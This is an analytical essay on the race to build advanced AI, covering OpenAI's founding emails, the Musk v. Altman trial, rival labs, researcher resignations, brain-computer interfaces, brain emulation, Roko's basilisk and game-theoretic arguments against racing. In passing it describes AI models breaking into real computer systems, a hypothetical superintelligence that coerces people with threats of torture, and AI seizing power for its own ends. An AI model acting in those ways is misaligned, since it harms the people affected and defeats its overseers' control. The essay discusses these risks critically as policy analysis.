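On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit. The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

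Altman argued in two sentences that AI could not be stopped and that someone should therefore beat Google to it. He did not ask whether AI could be slowed, or whether a second well-funded lab would make Google hurry. His plan the following month did make safety "a first-class requirement". When it was unclear how to use the technology for the good of the world, five people would decide, and he proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires.

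Google was the obvious rival because in 2014 it had bought DeepMind, a London lab led by Demis Hassabis. Musk also distrusted Larry Page, Google's co-founder. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Musk's 2026 testimony that Page had called him a "specieist", someone who favours his own species over machines. Musk regarded Ilya Sutskever, a leading Google researcher, as OpenAI's most crucial recruit, and PC Gamer reports his testimony that poaching such researchers caused his falling-out with Page. By founding a lab to guard against Google, Musk therefore lost his best chance of changing its leaders' minds.

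In February 2016 Musk told his colleagues that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years. He added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", and wanted OpenAI to have "a high sense of urgency". Senator McMahon had reasoned the same way about the Soviet hydrogen bomb. In both cases the reasoning leaves out the harm of hurrying when the rival is further behind than one thinks. Three days later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He had good evidence of DeepMind's talent and Google's money, but in these messages he gave no evidence that Hassabis wanted to rule the world.

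OpenAI and DeepMind were bidding against each other for staff before OpenAI had produced any research. On the day of OpenAI's launch in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole staff, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. OpenAI had offered its founding team $175,000 each. The day after the launch, it raised each offer by $100,000 and asked them to promise to ignore other offers. Musk had already told his colleagues to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, because he thought the smaller figure would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending.

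OpenAI's founders had also planned to share their research, partly so that no single company would control it. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the published version, warned Musk that sharing it could make the world less safe. Sutskever replied to his colleagues that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He considered sharing everything the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

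Two years later Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work for Musk at Tesla, gave Musk a competitive reason for the same change. He said that a lab that kept publishing but could not match Google's spending "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could immediately copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale. The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that Altman sent to Musk in draft in April 2018, predicts that the lab will publish less of its research, but gives only "safety and security concerns" as the reason.

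### The quarrel over who might become a dictator

When Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted OpenAI's announcement in 2015, he hoped the lab would enter the field as "a neutral group" and turn the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any one company. By July 2017 the plan had changed, and Sutskever wrote that OpenAI needed the best results in the field every year and "an overwhelming hardware advantage" to be in the business of building safe AGI. He wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and guessed that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware. The same month, Musk forwarded a news story about China's AI ambitions and suggested it was perhaps "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed, and sketched a path for OpenAI from nonprofit to for-profit company to government project.

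Musk wanted between 50 and 60 per cent of the shares in a for-profit OpenAI, according to Brockman. He told the others that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew. On 20 September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him and Altman with their doubts. They said that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one. They therefore thought it a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was truly his primary motivation.

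Within ten minutes, Musk replied that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to the nonprofit. The quarrel shows a difficulty in founding a lab to keep power out of the wrong hands. The founders had reasoned that nobody should trust Hassabis with AGI merely because he meant well. Two of them then saw that the same reasoning applied to Musk, and they had doubts about Altman too.

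In January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and that without dramatic action everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". Elimination here means losing a market and a say in the future, which is far short of death. Brockman agreed that OpenAI had to expand, but he also wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and said that the lab was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. He was still suspicious of the rival, and in the same email he described the Partnership on AI, a body meant to help companies and researchers cooperate, as something Hassabis had created "to steal OpenAI's thunder".

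The draft Charter turned Brockman's warning into a promise that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. This would typically happen once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A founder who cared more about being first than about the technology being in good hands would find such a promise very hard to keep. But the Charter leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is value-aligned, and OpenAI's founders started it because they judged that the leading lab was not value-aligned.

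Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That December he put its chance of being relevant beside Google at "0%. Not 1%" unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. He thought the lab would need billions of dollars a year. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

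### The trial and Brockman's notes

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charitable mission he had paid for. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, OpenAI responded that Musk wanted to undercut a competitor of xAI, the AI company he co-founded in 2023.

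The most damaging exhibits were Brockman's private notes. In September 2017 he wrote of a chance "to get out from Elon" and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The judge quoted this entry before the trial, according to Fortune (2026). Atkins (2026) reported from the courtroom, in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, that Brockman wrote it days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. By the time of the trial, his stake was worth about $30 billion, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026).

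Musk's lawyers put as much emphasis on an entry from November 2017. Brockman did not want to say that he was committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a public mission.) OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints more of the entry and argues that Brockman was explaining why he should not accept Musk's terms. The longer text supports OpenAI on that sentence, since Brockman was being scrupulous in avoiding a promise he feared he would break. It gives OpenAI less support on another line in the same entry, where Brockman predicts that Musk will "correctly" say "we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting the for-profit.

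Brockman's testimony also bears on why Musk left OpenAI. He said Musk told him in 2018 that he would build a competing AGI project inside Tesla, because the most important thing was to have a "counterweight to Google/Deepmind". The work would be secret because "the shareholders wouldn't like it", according to the live-blog entry *Open AI’s direct examination of Brockman is pretty sedate so far* (2026).

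The court never decided whether the founders misused Musk's money or believed what they wrote about Google. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims. Musk called this a technicality and promised to appeal, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

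### How far the messages reveal motives

The messages from 2015 and early 2016 are better evidence of sincerity than anything later, because they predate the lawsuits and Musk had little to gain from telling his own colleagues that he was losing sleep over DeepMind. But Altman's first email was a pitch to Musk, who was very rich and already worried about AI, and someone who wanted his money for other reasons might have written the same thing.

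From mid-2017 the founders were fighting over shares and titles, so their appeals to the mission were also bargaining moves. "You might become a dictator" was a serious warning about AGI, but it was also a useful argument against giving Musk the majority stake he wanted. The public record is also selective, because each side published what helped its case. OpenAI used its blog to publish the email in which Brockman said that it didn't matter who won if everyone died, while the note about a billion dollars came out through Musk's lawsuit.

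The founders' financial sacrifices are harder to fake. Musk donated about $38 million to a nonprofit in which he owned nothing. Brockman's salary notes from 2016 mention a Facebook engineer earning $800,000 a year who was close to accepting OpenAI's standard offer of $175,000 plus a $125,000 bonus. People who cared only about money would have stayed where they were, although the chance to be among the founders of AGI could attract ambitious people as well as altruistic ones. By the autumn of 2017, money had become a motive too. Brockman and Sutskever told Musk and Altman that they had let the prospect of "financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions, which was why they had not objected to Musk's control sooner.

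The founders probably did fear Google, and probably also wanted to be rich or in charge. A reader who commented on the archive guessed that if Musk had not argued with Page, he would have found some other fault in his competitors, though nobody can test this. Even if the founders' fear was sincere, their lab could still do harm, because they could be wrong about what founding it would do.

### Anthropic and xAI

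In 2021 a group of OpenAI staff, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, left to found Anthropic. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it expected AI to have an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's, perhaps within a decade. It was not confident that this would go well, since nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to be reliably helpful and harmless. It argued that many safety problems appear only in large models, so people who want to solve them need to work with frontier models. In a 2026 document describing the character it wants for its AI model, Claude, Anthropic called its position "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

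Anthropic's bet requires a smaller change to what would otherwise have happened than the goal in Altman's email did. Altman wanted somebody other than Google to be first. Anthropic's bet can succeed even if another lab is first, provided that Anthropic has by then changed how that lab works.

Musk's reasons for founding xAI were closer to Altman's in 2015. In March 2023 he registered the company and signed an open letter asking all labs to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months. When he presented xAI in July, he said that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic. He described xAI as an alternative to Google and to OpenAI, which by then had Microsoft's backing. He had helped found OpenAI as a check on Google, and he founded xAI as a check on both. Its stated purpose was to understand the universe,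 and Musk argued, with little evidence, that an AI built to be curious and to seek the truth would want to keep humanity around because humanity is interesting.

### What happens when a careful lab enters

A lab can make the world more dangerous by entering a race, even if it is as careful as it claims. Suppose that AGI built by Google would carry a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and AGI built by a new lab would carry a 5 per cent risk. If the new lab has a 30 per cent chance of finishing first and Google stays as careful as before, the overall risk falls to 8.5 per cent (0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 10). But if the competition makes Google cut corners and its risk rises to 13 per cent, the overall risk is 10.6 per cent, higher than the 10 per cent without the new lab. The new lab's entry increases the overall risk if it raises Google's by more than about two percentage points. This calculation assumes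 that competition does not make the new lab less careful too.

Google sped up its AI releases after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By 2021 Google had a conversational model called LaMDA, which it showed to the public but did not release widely. At first it remained cautious after ChatGPT's launch. Its head of AI still told staff that the company had to move more conservatively than a start-up because wrong answers would damage its reputation. But in December the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. In April it merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and in December 2023 it released Gemini, the model they had built together. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google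 respond.

OpenAI's defenders can reply that somebody would have released a popular chatbot soon anyway. They have a point, because Google had published the design behind all these models in 2017, and Anthropic had trained a version of Claude by the spring of 2022. But the episode is awkward for the founders' argument, since they started OpenAI as a precaution against somebody less careful. The New York Times reported in 2023 that OpenAI's executives had hurried ChatGPT out partly because they worried that other companies would release chatbots first. Anthropic, one of the few companies able to do so, wrote in *Core Views* that it had chosen to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. Its restraint delayed the race by a few months at most, until OpenAI released ChatGPT.

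The new labs also did not replace the rival they feared. OpenAI's lead with GPT-4 did not last, and Google recovered enough that OpenAI declared a "code red" of its own, according to Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma*. In 2026, commentators in *Does Google even want to win at AI?* thought that Google had again fallen behind the frontier. That ranking changes every few months, and even if they are right, Google still has the money and staff to catch up. Google also profits from its challengers. Anthropic, in which Hassabis was an early investor, has committed to spend $200 billion on Google's cloud services over five years, according to Sherwood News.

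Each new lab added a competitor, and some labs supplied the founders of later ones. By 2024, the four men who argued about dictatorship in September 2017 were split among three labs: Altman and Brockman ran OpenAI, Musk had xAI, and Sutskever had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence. Anyone who distrusts all the existing labs can use the founders' argument to start another, which gives others one more lab to distrust.

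Whether more competitors are a good thing depends on which danger one fears. OpenAI's founders were afraid that a single company would control AGI. In 2016, Brockman proposed telling a magazine that many agents with similar capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check", and the founders have had some success here, since no company has been alone at the frontier for long. But if the main danger is that somebody loses control of an AI, more labs mean more chances for it to happen and less time for each to be careful. Another reader of the archive argued, as critics do, that OpenAI intensified a race in which DeepMind had previously had no real competition.

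### The labs' replies

Labs that build a technology they fear usually defend the decision first by pointing to their influence on industry standards. In September 2023 Anthropic published a safety framework, a set of rules on which safeguards must be in place before it trains or releases a more dangerous model. OpenAI published one in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which competitors copy good practice because they do not want to look careless. The sequence fits his account, although governments were also pressing for such rules. It is the best evidence that a careful lab can improve its rivals' safety practices, but the frameworks are voluntary and competition can also weaken them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate.

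One defense of these labs is that some safety research requires the best models. Anthropic has published a good deal of such research, including methods for tracing what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. This justifies having access to frontier models but does not obviously justify selling them, which is what puts pressure on rivals. The labs answer that training a frontier model costs far more than donors will give, so they have to fund the research by selling products. OpenAI's history supports their claim about funding, but it also shows that a lab that depends on revenue from its products has to keep them competitive.

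A frontier lab also has a voice in policy that an outside critic lacks, because politicians listen to people who run large companies and know the technology. Anthropic publicly supported California's 2025 law on frontier AI, and when Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, heads of rival companies answered him within days. But politicians also have reason to wonder whether a company is asking for rules because they would benefit it, and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is unlikely to have eased that suspicion.

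These benefits are real, but they are hard to weigh against the harm of a faster race, because nobody can know what would have happened if Altman had never sent his email. Google might have kept LaMDA in the laboratory for another five years, or Facebook might have forced Google to release it within one. If AI is coming anyway, it is also harder to argue that one more lab will make a difference. If somebody else would soon have built whatever OpenAI built, then OpenAI did little to speed up AI, but it also did little to decide who would be first. A founder therefore has to argue that others would have built the capable models anyway, but without the same care. Anthropic can make that argument with some support from its published research and its framework. It was harder to make in 2015, when DeepMind's head was himself worried about the dangers of AI and OpenAI's founders could only promise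 to be more careful.

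## Joining the builders, or speeding up a rival technology

An engineer who joins a frontier lab cannot claim, as its founders could, that her choice will determine which company builds AGI first, because someone about as good will take the job if she turns it down. She may still accept because she expects AI to make human labour worthless and wants to be rich before then. She fears joining what people in Silicon Valley call the "permanent underclass". Elimination here means losing one's livelihood with no way of ever earning another.

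### The permanent underclass

People with no savings can now build some by working. If AI could do the same work for less, wages would fall towards the cost of running the AI, and income would come mostly from owning things such as shares, land and computer chips. People who owned nothing would then have no way to start saving. *The Permanent Grind Class*, a blog post sceptical of this idea, reports that tech workers in San Francisco conclude from it that class positions will freeze and that only a few years remain to become rich.

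The belief requires AI to replace nearly all labour within years, the owners to keep their gains instead of losing them to taxes, and the new order to last. Someone who accepts all of this has a reason to get rich, but not necessarily to build AI, since she could work elsewhere and buy shares in companies that make chips or run data centres. Labs attract her because they pay unusually well, partly in their own shares, which should gain most in the world she fears.

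Each person who joins for this reason makes the problem slightly worse for the others. Suppose that 1,000 engineers join the labs and each brings AGI forward by half a day. None of them would notice her own effect, but together they bring it forward by about sixteen months, which leaves all of them less time to save.

The blog post's author asked friends how much money it would take to escape, and the lowest answers were around $10 million. One friend wanted more than $20 million because a school that teaches with AI charges over $75,000 a year. Another wanted $50 million so that his parents and siblings could have homes too. People usually raised the subject as a joke, but the person joking would turn out to have recently started working harder than ever. Moneywise, a personal finance site, describes similar anxiety among tech workers with six-figure salaries.

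Better evidence comes from Jasmine Sun, a journalist who interviews researchers at frontier labs about their beliefs. In June 2026 she told Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that she likes to ask them what an ordinary 17-year-old should do to prepare for the future, and that almost all said they had no idea. Most people she knows in the industry expect AI to displace large numbers of workers within a few years, but they disagree about what comes afterwards, and some expect more jobs than ever. Wanting to escape the underclass was one of several motives she found, along with optimism about what AI will do for humanity and a belief that nobody can stop it.

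Sun's interviews were off the record, so nobody else can check them, and the blogger talked to friends. Neither counted how many people took a job at a lab because of this fear. People also give reasons for their behaviour after the fact. As the blogger points out, a founder who cannot stop working may prefer to say that he is building an ark, and the story helps him get long hours out of his staff. The evidence shows that the belief is common in some San Francisco circles, but not that it has sped up AI.

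Economists who have considered the question mostly expect something much milder. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* collected forecasts from 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. They expected AI to improve greatly by 2030 but the American economy to stay close to its historical trends. On average they gave a 14 per cent chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which by 2030 AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all industrial work faster than people.

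Even in that scenario, the median economist expected 55 per cent of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62.6 per cent in 2025, and attributed only about half of the fall to AI. The richest tenth of Americans would own 80 per cent of the country's wealth. They last owned that much in 1939, and their share fell over the following decades, so great inequality has not always been permanent. A believer can reply that employers still needed workers' labour in 1939.

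The economists may not have taken the rapid scenario seriously enough, since it is hard to see why companies would go on hiring so many people if machines did nearly everything better. Some of them answered that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that power stations and factories take years to build. In the working paper behind the survey, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that the experts' disagreement comes mainly from differing beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from beliefs about how fast AI will improve. Researchers at a lab know more than economists about the speed of progress, but that does not settle the question that divides the experts. The survey is good evidence against the idea that only a few years remain, but weaker evidence about what would happen if AI could do everything.

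The policy analyst Anton Leicht also objects, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, that the people who might become an underclass can still vote, and that the American government could tax the labs, take them over or shut them down. In May 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren cited Silicon Valley's warnings of a permanent underclass when she called for new taxes on wealth and data centres, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). As more people believe the prediction, support may grow for measures that would prevent it.

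Leicht thinks lab employees should be the least worried, because they own shares and work in a very strong job market. He is more concerned about the 193 countries that have no frontier lab to tax or regulate. When Anthropic gave selected users early access to its Mythos model in April 2026, the first list included no company or government outside the United States. These countries could try to build their own frontier AI, but Leicht expects them to fail for lack of money and talent. If they then forced their companies to use an inferior domestic model, those companies would struggle to export. He advises them instead to secure access to foreign AI and learn to use it well.

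### Those who left

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned from Anthropic and gave up shares that would have vested two months later. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, images and code. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that a friend tried to talk him out of this work because it could be dangerous for the world. He stayed, worried about superintelligence but assuming that governments would coordinate to slow AI down if they ever had to. In 2026 he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and a week before he resigned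 he switched from training models to safety research, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. He had therefore tried both of the usual ways to make dangerous work more acceptable, joining the most careful builder and doing the most careful job there.

He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. In remarks quoted at length in NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, he said Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed that "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". This is the founders' argument, reported by an employee who no longer believed it. He also asked researchers at the labs whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or use the moment to call for different conditions.

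Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports from an Axios interview with Coxon that he had been at Anthropic for four months, and that employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. Someone whose main fear was the permanent underclass would have waited. The sacrifice makes it hard to dismiss his warning as advertising for Anthropic's products, although he still owned shares in OpenAI and was in no danger of poverty. His sincerity does not show that he was right, and he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors. He expected it would have to, because a company under pressure to race must cut corners. He also thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped colleagues justify pushing ahead.

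Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI act as people intend), publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but he stayed. He and Coxon could share the same view of the danger and consistently make different choices, because their departures would have different effects. Coxon had spent nearly all of his career making models more capable, so a lab without him might be very slightly slower. If Hubinger left, Anthropic would lose a leading safety researcher and might go just as fast. But the same reasoning will keep almost any safety researcher at a lab, however badly the lab behaves, unless she decides in advance what would make her leave. A safety researcher can also leave a lab and keep working on safety, as Joe Benton did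 when he left Anthropic's safety team in August for METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do.

Coxon's departure mattered mostly because he made it public. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Hindustan Times recounts that within days Amodei called for a slower pace and his rivals agreed. Some of this would probably have happened without Coxon, since Anthropic disclosed that same week that its models had broken into real computer systems for a fourth time. Critics called the resignation part of a coordinated campaign for rules that would favour the largest companies. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and asked people in AI safety for advice afterwards. Most people who quit a lab get far less attention, and those who stay can also press for restraint, as employees did in a letter in July 2026.

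Coxon heard his former colleagues call the next year or two "crunch time for humanity", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. The tech workers who want $10 million before AGI arrives have a similar deadline in mind. A short deadline makes it harder for both groups to leave, because those who want money have no time to earn it elsewhere and those who want to help expect the important decisions very soon.

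### Brain-computer interfaces

Some people who fear AI want to speed up a different technology that would let humans keep pace with it. Elon Musk said in 2016 that even if a superintelligence were benign, humans would be like house cats compared with it. That year he co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain and pass them to a computer. In 2020 he gave "If you can't beat em, join em" as the company's mission statement.

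Musk thinks AI will leave people behind because they communicate with it so slowly. They take in a great deal through their eyes but can express themselves only by talking or by typing with their thumbs. With a fast enough link, a person could use AI as directly as she uses her own memory, and the AI would be part of her instead of a rival. This would keep her useful and keep AI under human direction.

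The bottleneck may be the brain itself, in which case a faster connection to a computer would not help much. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister collected measurements of how quickly people type, play video games and solve puzzles. They estimated that human thought and action proceed at about 10 bits per second, while the senses gather information at about a billion. They predicted that Musk would communicate with a computer through an implant at about the same 10 bits per second, and could just as well use a telephone. Chess also gives some reason to doubt that pairing people with computers will help for long. For a while, a strong player working with a computer could beat the computer alone, but the programs improved until the human partner had little to add.

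Neuralink put its first implant in a person in January 2024. The patient, Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed below the shoulders, learned to move a cursor by thinking. Most of the implant's fine threads pulled out of his brain tissue in the following weeks, but after changes to the software he reached about 8 bits per second, compared with about 10 for the company's engineers using a mouse. By early 2026 around twenty people had the implant, nearly all with severe paralysis. These are impressive results for someone who cannot use his hands, and they may lead to better treatments for many others. But the implant restores part of what a healthy person can already do, and Musk's argument depends on a device that goes far beyond healthy human ability.

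Sam Altman made a similar case in *The Merge*, a December 2017 essay. He guessed humans would either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.) He thought two species that both wanted to dominate the planet would come into conflict, so it would be better for them to be on one team. His idea of a merger included both electrodes in the brain and close friendship with a chatbot. He also wrote that the world needed to coordinate, which would take time.

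In January 2026, Merge Labs, a company Altman co-founded, announced about $250 million in investment. It aims to connect with neurons using molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes, to avoid placing implants in brain tissue. The work is at the research stage and has not yet produced anything that could protect people.

OpenAI was one of the investors, and it said that brain-computer interfaces would give people a natural way to use AI. An interface that makes AI more useful also makes it more profitable, and some of the profit pays for more capable AI. The device can therefore speed up the threat it was meant to protect people from. It also creates new dangers, since a link that can write to the brain as well as read from it would give an AI, or the company that runs it, more direct influence over the user than any screen does.

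If the implants worked as Musk hopes, they would also put pressure on people who didn't want them, who would now fear falling behind other people rather than AI. Suppose a law firm finds that lawyers with implants do twice as much work. A lawyer who would rather not have brain surgery would have to accept it or look for another job, and she would have little time to wait for evidence of its long-term effects.

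### Copying the brain into software

Whole brain emulation would go further. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described how scientists might preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and scan them under a microscope. Software would then reconstruct every neuron and its connections, and a computer would simulate their activity. If the simulation was good enough, it would think and remember as the original person did.

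Supporters hope that emulations could match AI because they would be software too. They could run faster than a living brain, make copies of themselves and work day and night on controlling AI. They would also start with human values, which nobody yet knows how to build into an AI reliably. But an emulation of a ruthless person would be ruthless, and even a kind one might change after experiencing a thousand years in a single calendar year.

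Emulation is much further from use than brain-computer interfaces are. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm, *C. elegans*, in 1986, but no simulation yet reproduces everything the worm does. In 2024 a team published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Another project mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain in 2025. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's. A map of the connections also leaves out much that a simulation needs, such as how strong each one is and how it changes with learning.

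Anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years therefore has little reason to think emulation will arrive first. Very capable AI might speed up scanning and neuroscience, but by then the AI that people wanted protection from would already exist.

The research could also help to build that AI. Long before scientists can copy a whole person, they may learn enough about how the brain works for somebody to use its methods in a machine with no human values. Bostrom gave this warning in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book that Coxon read at school. The warning has some historical support, because studies of cats' visual systems partly inspired the design of the neural networks that learned to recognise images in the 2010s. Today's AI companies rely much less on neuroscience than on data and computing power, so the danger may be smaller than Bostrom thought. But if brain research can contribute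 little to AI, it is also less likely to catch up with AI.

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), by Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg, considers whether emulation would be dangerous even without AI, and concludes that much depends on which part of the technology arrives last. If scanning and neuroscience are ready while computers are still slow, one emulation might need a machine costing $1 billion. Its owner would gain a single worker, and others would have time to adjust. If scanning or neuroscience is ready only after computing has become a million times cheaper, the same $1 billion would buy a million workers at once. Whoever was first might then have a decisive advantage, and rivals who foresaw this would have a strong reason to race.

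Eckersley and Sandberg thought it would probably be safer for brain emulation to come sooner, while computers are slow. This is a reason to hurry that has nothing to do with beating a rival. They also thought the risk depended on computer security. Emulation would be more likely to upset the balance between countries if computing power were easy to steal. If owners could protect their machines, it would be safer to develop the technology openly, so that no single group could get far ahead. Computing has become much cheaper since 2013 and emulation is still remote, so the slow, expensive start they preferred is now less likely.

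### Roko's basilisk

In the cases so far, people fear what others will do with a technology, or what it will do to everyone. In July 2010 a user named Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, in which the technology threatens only those who fail to help build it. He imagined a future superintelligence that wanted to have existed as early as possible and would punish people who had known it might be built but had not helped, perhaps by torturing simulated copies of them. People who foresaw this would help out of fear, so the AI would come sooner. The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for years, which made it famous. Readers named it after the basilisk, a mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it, because the threat was supposed to apply only to those who had heard of it.

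The argument fails because the AI, once it existed, would have nothing to gain from carrying out the threat. Torturing people would use up resources and could not make it exist any earlier. Roko's reply drew on theories of decision-making in which an agent keeps to a policy because others can predict it. But people in 2010 could not predict what a particular future AI would do in nearly enough detail, and someone who firmly ignores such threats gives it no reason to make them. There is also no reason to single out this AI from all the others one can imagine, including one that punishes people who did help. The threat also depends on people giving in to it, since nobody would build the AI out of fear if everyone ignored the threat.

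## When racing harms the racer

Several writers argue that a government should refuse to race, even though ignoring a real rival is risky, because a race would leave it worse off than mutual restraint and might harm it even if it won. Unlike a moral objection, this argument should persuade even a government that cares only about its own country, if it is correct.

### Why winning might not be worth it

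In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) start from two assumptions that advocates of racing usually make: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational actors that put survival first. If both are true, they argue, a race is extremely dangerous for everyone in it. A rival that expects to lose has a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes. The leader has to hurry, which makes it more likely to lose control of what it builds. Even if it keeps control, the few people in charge of the system will have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which endangers liberal democracy.

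The United States built the atomic bomb first, but that did not make Americans safe. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of escalation to nuclear war at "1 in 3 to even", according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. This does not show, however, that Americans would have been safer if only the Soviet Union had had the bomb, which is the alternative people fear when they reason about races.

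Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the winner would still face dangers that good engineering cannot remove. Making AI do what its makers intend would remove the danger of an AI that seizes power for its own ends. But a small group could still use AI to rule everyone else, and a frightened rival could still start a war. People could also gradually hand over so many decisions that they no longer control their own societies, or a series of disruptions could together cause a collapse. Dealing with these dangers takes laws, treaties and institutions, which a race leaves little time to build.

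They also think that racing weakens safety research. Much of this research consists of testing whether a lab's next model is too dangerous, and the results are of little use to a lab that cannot risk stopping. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI, so they will know less about safety by the time AI reaches any given level of ability. Even if researchers learn most from the most capable models, as a racer might argue, a faster schedule only provides those models sooner, without allowing more time to study them.

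Winning the race may also bring less of an advantage than racers think. A lead of one AI generation may not be enough to dominate a rival, and a lead of many generations is hard to build if the rival can steal the work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which only the top level can keep out the most determined foreign governments. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three.

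They express these arguments as payoffs. In the racers' view, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival races, which is a prisoner's dilemma. The dangers of a race lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, and doubts about the prize lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, the one that is better whatever the rival does.

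That is true only in a strict sense. With the new numbers, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back (3 against 3) and better if the rival races (1 against 0). A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case for restraint also depends on two further claims they make, that cooperation has benefits of its own and that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

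The AI researcher Katja Grace argues that although AI companies are clearly going as fast as they can, this does not show that going fast is their best choice, even on selfish grounds. She compares them to cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through the gates before their enemies get one. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers, so a neighbouring city's horse is not, by itself, a good reason to bring in a bigger one. She objects to confusing what people are doing with what is in their interest because people use the supposed race to justify endangering others and giving up on agreements they haven't tried to reach.

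Whether a country should race to build AI depends on how likely the AI is to harm the country itself, how much the country would gain if the AI were safe, and what would happen to the country without it. In a simple model, the question of whether to race has an exact answer.

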